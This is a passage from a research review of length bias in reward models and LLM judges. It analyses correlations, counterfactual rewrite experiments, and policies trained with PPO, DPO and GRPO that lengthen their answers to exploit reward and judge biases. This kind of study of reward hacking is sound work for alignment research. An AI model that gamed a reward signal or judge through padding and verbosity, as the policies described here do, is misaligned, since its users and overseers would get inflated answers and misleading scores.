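Both reward models therefore follow length more than the raters did, but some of the difference would appear even in a perfect reward model. If raters had a 58% chance of preferring the longer answer in every pair, a perfect reward model would score the longer answer higher every time. It would agree with raters in all the pairs where they chose the longer answer and in none of the others. To measure how much a reward model exaggerates the preference for length, researchers would have to compare the size of its score leads with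 the raters' choices. An answer with a lead of 1 should be the raters' choice about 73% of the time. If raters chose longer answers with that lead only 60% of the time, the reward model would be overstating their preference for length.

### Pooled and within-prompt correlations

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found a weaker relation between score and length than Singhal and colleagues did with the same Anthropic dataset. They scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on the dataset, plotted the scores against the logarithm of length, and described the correlation as strong. In their separate analysis of the evaluation data, however, the coefficients were only about 0.39 with BLOOMZ, 0.27 with LLaMA and 0.18 with Alpaca, three language models used in their experiments. The dataset mixes helpful and harmless replies, which may weaken the relation, since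 the harmlessness reward model of Singhal and colleagues preferred shorter answers.

Shen and colleagues treat length as a confounder, a factor that affects the labels and is also related to the content of the answers. They suggest that length and content may have a common cause, or that annotators may tend to favour longer text, but their data does not distinguish between these explanations.

The correlation between length and reward can also depend on whether researchers pool answers to many prompts or compare only answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model scores travel itineraries higher than arithmetic answers, and itineraries are longer. The pooled correlation would be positive even if the reward model ignored length when comparing answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N compares only answers to one prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for it.

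Fein and colleagues reported pooled and within-prompt figures for five openly available reward models. Three belong to the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 family and share a training procedure but start from different language models. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth, which OpenAssistant released in 2023, starts from DeBERTa, an older and smaller type of model. The pooled figures come from RewardBench 2, a reward model benchmark that covers several kinds of task. For the within-prompt figures, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 512 general instructions from AlpacaEval and to each of 807 school mathematics questions from GSM8K.

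| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within prompt, AlpacaEval | Within prompt, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |

The pooled figures are rank correlations, which measure whether longer answers tend to rank higher without assuming a linear relationship. The within-prompt figures are the same kind of correlation that Singhal and colleagues used. Differences between the columns could therefore come from the benchmark or the statistic. But when Fein and colleagues also pooled the AlpacaEval answers, the average size of the correlation was about 0.32, compared with 0.10 within prompts for the same answers and five reward models. Most of the pooled relation came from differences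 between prompts. Some of the drop may be because answers to one prompt vary less in length, which lowers a correlation even if the reward for each extra word is the same.

For the four newer reward models, the within-prompt correlations are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found, and on mathematics they are close to zero. Curating their training data against verbosity probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the DeBERTa model's data wasn't curated this way and it still reached only 0.17 and 0.30. The answers being scored also matter. Singhal and colleagues tested each reward model on the kind of prompt it had been trained on, whereas Fein and colleagues used the same general instructions and mathematics questions for all five.

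### Is the relation a straight line?

A correlation coefficient can hide the shape of the relation between length and score. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from the answer's length alone. The predicted score rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly.

Lamparth and colleagues consider this flattening consistent with diminishing returns, since each additional token tends to add less information as an answer gets longer. If so, the curve may partly reflect an accurate judgement of quality. A shortage of long answers in the training data could also flatten the curve, because the reward model would have had few examples to learn from.

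The bend at 100 tokens does not appear in every setting. Answers in the Stack setting averaged more than 200 tokens, and the correlation there was still 0.55. The logarithmic plot of Shen and colleagues allows for a more gradual flattening. A straight line on that scale would mean that each doubling of length adds the same amount to the score, so going from 50 to 100 tokens would add as much as going from 200 to 400.

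The shape of the curve relating length to score matters for extremal Goodhart. In Gao and colleagues' example, the reward model learns that longer answers are better without limit. The reward models Zhao and colleagues studied did not learn this within the range of lengths they observed, and human ratings in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* also stopped rising when answers became repetitive. Neither result covers the much longer answers a policy might write under optimization, where the score depends on how the reward model extrapolates.

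### What the correlations establish

The condition for regressional Goodhart holds in all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets if the labels are taken as the measure of quality. Longer answers are preferred more often, but always choosing the longer answer would mismatch the label in 37% to 44% of pairs. The reward models' most confident errors also tend to favour longer answers. Selecting for a high score will therefore also select for some length beyond what the labels support. How much this affects true quality is unknown, because none of the datasets measures quality separately from the label.

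The correlation between length and reward doesn't show that length itself causes a higher reward, because longer answers also differ in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues note that reward scores rise with length when the extra tokens carry real information, so some of the correlation should remain even in a good reward model. Length also accompanies less desirable features. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Beigi and colleagues in which a detector trained to spot answers that exploited a reward model's length bias could also spot answers that exploited its bias towards flattery, and vice versa. A reward model might respond to the information or the flattery and only appear to respond to length.

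Fein and colleagues' results on GSM8K show that the correlation between length and reward can be a poor guide to the effect of adding words. They had a language model rewrite correct solutions, which averaged 171 words, into verbose versions averaging 477 words with the same final answer. They checked how often each reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one. With the verbose version, the DeBERTa model's rate rose from 49.5% to 83.7%, in line with its positive correlation. The Allen Institute model's rate fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, and the three Skywork models' rates fell by between 7 and 14 points. Yet these four newer models' scores had almost no correlation with length among natural answers to questions of the same kind, and their pooled correlations on RewardBench 2 were positive.

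## Experiments that change length and hold content fixed

To learn how added words affect a reward model's score, researchers have to add words to an answer and compare the scores. These words can be padding or elaboration, but only padding tests for causal Goodhart, because it holds content fixed.

*Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) describes a test that separates the effect of length from the effect of content. The researchers lengthened real answers with text from answers to unrelated prompts, repetitions of material already in the answer, or new and relevant material from other answers to the same prompt. A score that only followed length would rise by a similar amount in all three cases. The paper's score, which estimates how much a reply adds to a conversation, barely changed with unrelated or repeated text and rose much more with new, relevant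 text. This score is not a reward model trained on preferences, so the result isn't evidence about length bias in reward models, but the same test would work on them.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives an example from a reward model built on the language model Qwen3-32B. For the question "What is the capital of Italy?", the answer "Rome" scored highest. "It is Rome" scored lower, and so did "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", which adds a correct fact that nobody asked for. On this one prompt, the reward model gave lower scores to both padding and unnecessary elaboration.

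### Rewriting the answer twice

Appended text often reads awkwardly, so many experiments have a language model rewrite the whole answer at a new length. The rewrite is meant to be a counterfactual, the same answer with only its length changed, but the rewriter usually changes other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typing errors even when they told it to change only the property under study.

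In one test, Reber and colleagues measured how a reward model's score changed when a film review began with a vowel, which should not matter. A review that began with a vowel and was full of typing errors scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the errors, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to begin with a vowel again. This version also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly showed no effect.

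The same method works for length. Let $y_L$ be a longer rewrite of a short answer, and let $y_{LS}$ be a shorter rewrite of $y_L$. The estimated effect of length is the average of

$$r(x, y_L) - r(x, y_{LS})$$

If an answer was originally long, GPT-4o shortens it and then lengthens it. Reber and colleagues prove that the average equals the true effect if the rewriter's side effects are equally likely in both directions and add an amount to the reward that does not depend on the property under study.

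They applied the method to several leading reward models. The estimated effect of length was much smaller than in the naive comparison, which subtracts the average score of short answers from that of long ones. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Differences between prompts probably explain part of the gap between the two estimates, because the naive comparison pools answers to different questions, and the pooled correlations Fein and colleagues reported were also weaker when measured within prompts.

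Reber and colleagues also print eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a dataset of plain-language explanations, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. When each original is compared with its first rewrite, the longer version scores higher all eight times, by 0.019 on average. When the two rewrites are compared, the longer version scores higher five times out of eight, by 0.002 on average. Eight examples are too few to establish the size of the effect, but they show how much of an apparent length effect can come from GPT-4o tidying the text.

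For length, however, the rewriter's side effects are unlikely to be the same in both directions, because GPT-4o often lengthens an answer by adding facts. One of the eight answers lists "smaller form factors" as an advantage of solid-state drives, and the longer version explains what that means. The value of such facts becomes part of the estimated effect of length if the second rewrite removes them, and cancels out if it keeps them. In this example, the shorter rewrite kept some of the explanation.

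Leftover facts would normally raise the score of the longer version, so the method may overstate the effect of padding. The method could also understate the effect if the second rewrite stays longer than the original and the two versions differ little in length.

Reber and colleagues tested the method in a case where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They scored film reviews with a sentiment classifier, which should ignore length, and resampled the reviews until every positive one was long and every negative one short. The estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero throughout, while the estimate from one rewrite drifted and the naive estimate changed sharply. This shows that rewriting twice can remove a misleading correlation. But a sentiment classifier does not reward information, so the test could not be used to check whether the longer versions contained more information.

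### Swapping the lengths of two answers

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, asked whether changing length could reverse a reward model's choice between two answers. They started with 699,000 preference pairs from seven sources and sorted the answers into five length groups. They kept pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and in a different group from the other, and dropped those with the most extreme differences. They then drew 50,000 pairs at random from the remaining 225,358.

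Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each answer in a pair to the other's length, several times. It could add or remove filler, redundant expressions and repeated sentences, paraphrase, and change the format, but not change the meaning. The reward model then compared each rewrite with the original version of the other answer. Kim and colleagues counted a pair as length-biased if the model's original preference reversed in more than half of these comparisons, which happened in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.4%).

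Requiring more than half of the choices to reverse protects against mistaking a general improvement in the writing for length bias. If GPT-4o-mini made every text read better, the rewritten B would often beat A, but the rewritten A would also beat B, so at most about half of the choices would reverse. The requirement does not protect against content changing along with length. If shortening A removed useful details and lengthening B added some, a reward model with no length bias could reverse its choice in both kinds of comparison.

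Kim and colleagues used a separate classifier to check that the rewrites kept the original meaning. It rejected fewer than one in 200. This low rate could mean that GPT-4o-mini followed its instructions very well or that the classifier was lenient.

The 47.4% is also a share of only the pairs that qualified for the experiment, which were about a third of the dataset. If none of the excluded pairs were affected, the biased share of the whole dataset would be about 15%. The scores came from OpenLLaMA-3B, a small language model from 2023. Kim and colleagues call it a reference reward model but list the version trained on human preferences separately, so the 47.4% may not apply to a typical reward model.

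### Training on the rewritten pairs

Kim and colleagues then used the rewritten pairs to correct reward models. When a pair counted as length-biased, they paired the shortened A with the original B and labelled B the better answer. They also added pairs of equal length in which one answer had deliberately worse content. This gave 412,286 training examples.

The new labels replace the judgement in the original data with one based on a reward model's scores. If people had preferred A because of details that the shortening removed, training on the new label would teach the reward model to undervalue those details.

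The table shows how often four reward models scored the preferred answer higher. The baseline was trained on human preferences. ODIN is an earlier method that gives the reward model separate outputs for content and style. The first column of results covers only pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, in which the preferred answer was much shorter. RewardBench 1 is a benchmark of answer pairs covering several kinds of task.

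| Reward model | Arena pairs, shorter answer preferred | RewardBench 1, chat | RewardBench 1, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.9% | 71.8% | 48.6% |
| ODIN | 46.3% | 49.9% | 49.6% |
| Baseline, retrained on the new pairs | 49.3% | 49.1% | 50.6% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, trained on the new pairs | 50.8% | 46.6% | 48.6% |

The baseline chose the longer answer in three quarters of the Arena pairs, against people's preference. Retraining removed this tendency. Kim and colleagues conclude that their method reduces length bias without harming general performance, but the retrained models scored about 50% on the Arena pairs and on RewardBench 1 overall, which is no better than guessing between two answers. The baseline's average was no better than chance either. On chat, the baseline scored well above chance but the retrained models did not, possibly because the better answers there are often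 longer. The experiment shows that such training can remove a preference for length, but not that the models then judge answers by their content.

The policy results are more favourable. Kim and colleagues trained a policy against each reward model and used an automatic judge to compare its answers with those of Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat. The policy trained against the baseline won 28.5% of comparisons, and the one trained against the retrained baseline won 32.6% with answers about 45% shorter. The ODIN policy's answers were slightly shorter still, but it won only 11.3%, so brevity alone cannot explain the improvement. The cause is unclear, because the retrained baseline was poor at distinguishing good answers from bad ones on the benchmarks. Training against the original baseline did not lengthen the answers, although that model's scores correlated strongly with length.

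Fein and colleagues reduced reward models' response to verbosity without retraining them. They recorded a model's internal activations for verbose and concise versions of the same correct mathematics solutions and averaged the differences to find a direction associated with verbosity. They then subtracted the component in that direction from the activations before computing the score. This narrowed the gap between verbose and concise solutions both in the older DeBERTa model, which had favoured verbosity, and in newer models, which had penalized it, without reducing accuracy on the concise solutions. So, at least for school mathematics, the response to verbosity can be partly separated from the recognition of a correct answer.

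Mathematics also makes it easier to check that a rewrite has kept its content, since the final answer must stay the same. But the verbose solutions were so much longer than the originals that the newer models' lower scores for them might partly be a reasonable penalty for excessive length. That would still not justify scoring a correct solution below an incorrect one.

### Information or length?

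The experiments so far treat extra content as a nuisance to be kept out. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, instead propose that it explains most of the preference for length. Their main experiments concern LLM judges rather than reward models. They write the quality $Q$ that a judge sees in an answer as

$$Q \propto D + H$$

Here $D$ is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the answer, which depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity but not on length. $H$ is "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which tends to grow as the text becomes longer and more varied.

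In one experiment, GPT-4 answered 805 instructions normally and then again under various instructions about style. A GPT-4 judge compared each styled answer with the normal one, so a 50% win rate means no difference. Three copies of the same answer pasted together have the same information mass as one, and they won less than half the time. So did answers filled with trivial and unrelated details. Detailed answers that covered all the relevant aspects won more often than normal ones, and concise answers won less often. The judge therefore rewarded elaboration but not these kinds of padding.

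When Hu and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker Llama3-8B as judge, the copied answers won significantly more often. Llama3-70B agreed with GPT-4. Small models may favour longer answers partly because they cannot recognize repetition, although three judges are too few to establish a trend.

The experiments support the idea that desirability and information both matter, but they do not test whether the two add as in the formula. Entropy also cannot distinguish information the reader wants from information they don't. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers in several length ranges and compared them with its normal answers, which averaged 364 words. The win rate was 21% for answers averaging 146 words, rose to 71% at 708 words, then fell to 67% at 913 words. Information mass rose throughout. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, for example because very long answers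 are less consistent. The fall also fits an extremal failure like the one in the worked model.

People responded to detail about as strongly as the judge did. Twenty-five raters who worked in technology or research compared three language models' concise and detailed answers with GPT-4's normal answers. The table gives the win rates.

| Model that wrote the answers | Concise, people | Concise, GPT-4 judge | Detailed, people | Detailed, GPT-4 judge |
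|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.8% | 16.0% | 61.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama3-70B | 5.7% | 11.1% | 46.1% | 50.8% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 9.2% | 13.2% | 45.5% | 42.7% |

Asking GPT-4 for detailed rather than concise answers raised its win rate by 51 points among people and 50 with the judge. The increases were 40 points with both for Llama3-70B, and 36 among people and 30 with the judge for Qwen1.5-72B. If this judge overvalued detail, the people did too. The two can still disagree on individual questions. When the question was whether a tweet was offensive, the judge chose an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

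Hu and colleagues also scored the concise, normal and detailed answers with ten reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. They describe this as length bias, but by their own account the detailed answers contain more information, and people preferred them too. One would expect the same scores from reward models that respond to content. Scoring the copied answers would have been a better test of length bias.

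A correction that removes all of the preference for length will do harm if part of that preference is a preference for content. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues argue that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate because they ignored the legitimate influence of length on what people prefer. Lamparth and colleagues cite two corrections from that work, balancing lengths in the training data and giving the reward model a separate output for length. Both weakened the correlation between reward and length but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer.

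### How much of the length effect remains

Much of the apparent length effect in reward models disappears when researchers compare versions of the same answer. The remaining effect varies in direction, as Fein and colleagues' mathematics results show. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that length can still decide many close choices in a small model, but their rewrites may also have changed content. LLM judges have a large preference for elaboration, but only the weakest judge tested preferred pure repetition.

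A test for causal Goodhart has to measure quality as well as reward, and the evidence on quality is the thinnest. Reber and colleagues measured only reward. Hu and colleagues had raters judge concise and detailed answers, but a test of padding would have required the raters to judge the copies. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human votes on lengthened answers, but their example about exercise shows that lengthening could add new facts.

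The clearest case of causal Goodhart in these experiments is therefore the DeBERTa model on school mathematics, where the final answer provides a check on quality. Even there, the model's bias toward longer answers looked like an improvement, because Fein and colleagues lengthened only the correct solutions. If they had lengthened the incorrect ones instead, the same bias would probably have lowered the model's accuracy.

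## Experiments that optimize against a length-biased reward

When researchers rewrite an answer, they choose the added words, but a policy in training may raise its score through padding, elaboration or something no rewriter would think of. Singhal and colleagues trained policies against their reward models for WebGPT, Stack and RLCD using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the policy. They started from public versions of Llama-7B that other developers had fine-tuned on example answers.

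After 150 to 200 training steps, the old and new policies each answered 500 held-out prompts. The panel of simulated annotators chose between the two policies' answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length in the preference data | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Mean length before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Win rate against the starting policy | 58% | 58% | 63% |
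| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share of the gain | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Answers became longer in all three settings, and the annotators preferred the new ones. Some of the lengths are hard to interpret because Singhal and colleagues cut answers off at 256 tokens when measuring them. The Stack average was 257, so nearly every answer must have reached the limit. The researchers also report that the Stack policy tended to write without stopping.

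During training, answers on WebGPT and RLCD were limited to 156 tokens, so the reward model never scored a longer one. The WebGPT policy still averaged 230 tokens at test time. Answers that hit the limit during training still received a score, so the policy could do well without learning when to stop. Part of the growth in length on WebGPT may come from this rather than from any reward for tokens after the 156th.

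### How much of the reward came from length

The non-length reward gain in the table is an attempt to measure how much a policy would have improved if its answers had stayed the same length. Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers of both policies into buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket they subtracted the old policy's average score from the new policy's, and then averaged these differences, giving more weight to fuller buckets:

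$$G = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers from both policies in bucket $b$, and $N$ is the total. Suppose half of a policy's answers have about 50 tokens and score 0, and the other half have about 100 tokens and score 1. After training, nine in ten answers are long, but short ones still score 0 and long ones 1. The average score rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but $G$ is zero because the policy only moved answers between buckets.

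Almost all of the gain on WebGPT came from writing longer answers, compared with about half on Stack. Singhal and colleagues attribute the difference to the length limit, since the starting policy's answers on Stack were already close to it and the new policy had little room to gain by writing more. They add that features other than length may matter more for technical questions.

The WebGPT and Stack figures are fragile. A length bucket contributes only if both policies wrote answers of that length, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that answer lengths before and after training barely overlap in these two settings. The 2% on WebGPT therefore comes from comparing the longest answers of a policy that usually wrote about 100 tokens with the shortest answers of one that usually wrote 230. These answers are unusual for both policies and probably respond to different kinds of question.

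They repeated the runs with a KL penalty three times as large, which should have kept the policies closer together. On WebGPT it did, with answers averaging 120 tokens, close to the starting 100. The non-length share rose to 15%, but the total gain shrank to 0.20, so the non-length gain was still only 0.03. On Stack, answers still averaged 250 tokens, so the lengths probably overlapped little better than before. The non-length share was 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. The WebGPT result therefore holds in a fairer comparison, but the Stack result still hasn't really been tested in one.

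Even if measured perfectly, the non-length share of the reward gain would not distinguish the three Goodhart mechanisms. In the worked model the reward is the length, so two answers in the same bucket have nearly the same reward. The non-length gain is therefore zero whether a policy selects naturally long answers, pads short ones or adds useful facts. A low share shows that the policy increased its reward by writing more, but not whether the extra words made the answers better.

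### Rewarding length and nothing else

To find out how much a policy could achieve through length alone, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores content:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The score peaks at 1 for an answer of exactly $L$ tokens and falls to 0 for an empty answer or one of $2L$ tokens. They set $L$ to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They also tried this reward without the KL penalty. As a comparison that needs no training, they had the starting policy write eight answers to each prompt and kept the longest. Each cell gives the mean length in tokens and the win rate against a single answer from the starting policy.

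| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| Length-only reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight answers | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

With 500 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points. Within the precision of this test, the length-only reward with a KL penalty therefore did as well as the learned reward in every setting. Singhal and colleagues conclude that their reward models do not convincingly beat a simple rule based on length, and that progress other researchers report using such win rates deserves more suspicion.

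A preference for long answers among the simulated annotators would not fully explain the length-only policy's win rate, because picking the longest of eight answers gave longer text that won less often. On WebGPT, the longest of eight averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The gap was larger on RLCD, where the longest of eight averaged 117 tokens and won 52%, and the policy averaged 98 tokens and won 64%.

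They could still be biased towards length, though. The longest of eight samples is often the one that rambles, so a judge that favours length but penalises rambling could easily give it a win rate near 50%. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, a GPT-4 judge rewarded detail but not repetition, which suggests it is roughly that kind of judge. On Stack, where the longest of eight won 57%, length bias may explain most of the improvement or none of it. Only human evaluation could settle this, and the study included none.

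The longest-of-eight baseline also tests regressional Goodhart alone, because it only selects among natural answers by length. In the worked model, this selection would raise quality by about one unit. On WebGPT and RLCD, it did not detectably raise the win rate, so among natural answers to the same prompt, length was a very poor guide to what the annotators liked.

Training on length did better than selecting for it, which is odd for a reward that ignores content. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetitive text is very unlikely under the starting policy and would incur a large penalty, so saying more about the question may be the way to reach the target length with the smallest penalty. If they are right, the policy elaborated even though the reward would have scored padding just as highly. Increasing length directly then made answers better by the annotators'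 standard, which is the opposite of a causal failure. However, nobody checked whether the added text was elaboration, and the conclusion holds only for answers of up to about 250 tokens from a policy that stays near its starting point.

### Did quality fall at lengths nobody had rated?

For an extremal failure, answers must leave the range of lengths that raters compared and get worse there. WebGPT's raters may well have compared many answers as long as the policy's 230 tokens, even though answers in the preference data average 169, because lengths often vary a great deal within one dataset. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) report in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that preferred answers in the Anthropic dataset of helpful and harmless replies average 80 tokens with a standard deviation of 74. An answer of 230 tokens there would be about two standard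 deviations above the mean, which is long but not extremely rare.

Quality did not fall in that run either. Annotators, who may have favoured long answers, judged all three policies trained on a learned reward to be better than their starting points, so these results give no evidence of extremal failure.

The best candidate among these runs is the length-only reward on RLCD without a KL penalty. The preference data there averages 45 tokens, and this policy averaged 163. Its win rate was 51%, against 64% for the same reward with the penalty, a difference of about four standard errors. But Singhal and colleagues changed two things at once, because the answers were longer and nothing kept the policy close to fluent text. Without the penalty, 120 tokens of gibberish would get a perfect score from this reward, so quality could have dropped at any length.

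The other two settings add limited evidence. On Stack, removing the penalty barely changed length (252 tokens before, 248 after) and didn't change the win rate, which suggests that the penalty alone doesn't determine quality. On WebGPT, length rose from 118 to 167 tokens, about the average for the preference data, and the win rate fell from 56% to 53%, which is within the noise. So judged quality fell clearly only where length rose far above the data's average. However, the RLCD policy had to double the length of its answers to reach its target, while the Stack policy had to add only a quarter, so the RLCD policy had more opportunity to go wrong in other ways.

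The RLCD run may also have gone badly. It overshot its 120-token target by 43 tokens. A 163-token answer earns a length reward of 0.64, while a 98-token answer, the average length with the penalty in place, earns 0.82. A policy that had optimized its reward well would not have ended up at 163 tokens.

### Longer answers without a reward model

Direct preference optimization, which uses no separate reward model, also lengthens answers. Singhal and colleagues found that answers grew longer on all three of their datasets, with the largest increase on WebGPT, from 100 tokens to 164. Park and colleagues studied the effect more closely with the language model Pythia 2.8B, using the Anthropic dataset and a set of Reddit post summaries.

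Raters in both datasets leaned only slightly towards longer answers. The preferred answer averaged 80 tokens against 76 for the other answer in the Anthropic data, and 38 against 35 in the Reddit data. The trained policies nevertheless wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and the smaller the KL penalty, the longer the answers. The best evidence that optimization can take length beyond what raters saw comes from Park and colleagues, who compared whole distributions of length and not just averages. They describe many of the policy's answers as well outside the range of the preference data.

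They also propose a mechanism. A policy trained this way has an implicit reward, the score that the method's formula assigns to each answer:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This implicit reward had little or no relation to length among answers from the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance among answers that the trained policy wrote. Park and colleagues conclude that the bias appears when the policy writes answers outside the range of its training data, which is what an extremal failure in a reward model would look like.

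Some of that contrast could be arithmetic. The logarithm in the formula is a sum with one term for each token. When the trained policy writes the answer, the average of each term is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so the sum tends to grow with the length of the answer even if the policy has no preference for length. This need not hold for answers from the preference data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the average implicit reward of preferred answers in the data should be negative if the starting policy had learned from those same answers. A regression on the policy's own answers would therefore find a link with length more easily than one on the data, whatever the policy had learned from its raters. A separately trained reward model would not have this problem, because its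 score is not a sum over tokens.

Park and colleagues also tested whether quality fell, using GPT-4 to compare the policy's answers with the preferred answers in the data. In the Anthropic runs, which made two passes through the data, the win rate peaked within the first tenth of the first pass, by which time the answers were already almost twice as long as the starting policy's. The answers kept getting longer for the rest of training.

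A plateau in the win rate is weaker evidence than a fall that the answers got worse, but the judge's likely bias strengthens it. If GPT-4 favours longer answers, as Park and colleagues assume, growing length alone should have raised the win rate a little. It didn't, so something else about the answers may have been getting worse. The same assumption casts doubt on the early peak, which could partly reflect GPT-4's preference for the first burst of length. Park and colleagues share this doubt and suspect that the model learned to exploit the judge's bias before it learned anything subtler.

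A second set of runs shows that the improvement did not come from the extra words. Park and colleagues added a term to the training objective that penalizes each token by a fixed amount. With that term, the win rate on the Anthropic data rose steadily through training. The final policy beat the uncorrected one with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. The paper also compares corrected runs under a weak KL penalty to uncorrected runs of the same average length under a strong one. The corrected runs had win rates almost 20% higher on the Anthropic data and almost 15% higher on the summaries. Stronger optimization could therefore improve the answers without lengthening them.

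Quality clearly fell in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using three variants of direct preference optimization and seven strengths of KL penalty. As the policies moved further from their starting point, the win rate rose and then fell, and the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning described the curve well. The policies with the weakest penalties were best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. With one of the variants, the largest model showed little or no decline.

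Length cannot be the only cause of that decline. When Rafailov and colleagues repeated the runs for the 2.8-billion-parameter model with the per-token penalty, which kept length under control, the win rate still rose and then fell. They suggest that the penalty may even have made the decline worse. The corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one when the policy stayed close to its starting point.

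Their analysis of the implicit reward suggests the same conclusion. Length explained more of that reward in smaller models and in models that had moved only a little from their starting point. They propose that a policy with limited capacity, or little room to move, relies on the simplest feature available. If so, a policy exploits length early and is also relying on other features by the time quality collapses. A failure caused by length running far out of range should instead grow with optimization. However, the regression has the arithmetic weakness described above, so this is only weak evidence.

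### Newer policies and much longer answers

The policies discussed so far wrote answers of a few hundred tokens at most. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on conversational prompts and let their answers grow to thousands of tokens. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward model was Skywork's Llama 8B model, one of the five that Fein and colleagues examined.

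They also trained each policy with a length control, which multiplies an answer's reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer relative to the others in its group. Each cell in the table gives the benchmark score and, in brackets, the mean length in tokens.

| | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
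| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |

Answers doubled or nearly tripled in length, although in Fein and colleagues' tests this reward model's scores hardly rose with length among answers to the same prompt. Those tests used different prompts and answers, and training can amplify a weak preference.

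In every row, the policy with length control scored at least as high as the one without it, with answers roughly half as long. On AlpacaEval, Qwen3-4B trained without length control fell from 40.1 before training to 33.9, the only run in this group where a very long policy lost quality outright. The size of the loss is uncertain because AlpacaEval has a version that adjusts the win rate for length, which Li and colleagues cite. If that version produced these scores, some of the fall may come from the adjustment rather than the judge's preferences.

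Li and colleagues describe the growth as the policy exploiting the reward model's bias toward length. Their training curves make this less obvious. The Qwen3-8B policy reached the same reward with the length control as without it, so it did not need the extra thousand tokens to score well. Longer answers may have been the easiest way to raise the score early in training, and nothing in training then shortened them. The curves fit this explanation, since the controlled policy's answers grew at first and then shrank while its reward held up. If this explanation is right, the reward model's error was mainly that it failed to penalize length, rather than that it gave a large bonus for it.

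Quality can also fall for reasons other than length. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and the 30-billion-parameter GLM-4.7-Flash against the same Skywork reward model, using a group-based algorithm similar to GRPO. Average length grew by only about 10%. GLM-4.7-Flash's scores on the judged benchmarks rose from 28 to 60 on hard prompts and from 48 to 81 on creative writing, but its score on IFBench, which tests instruction following, fell from 53 to 40.

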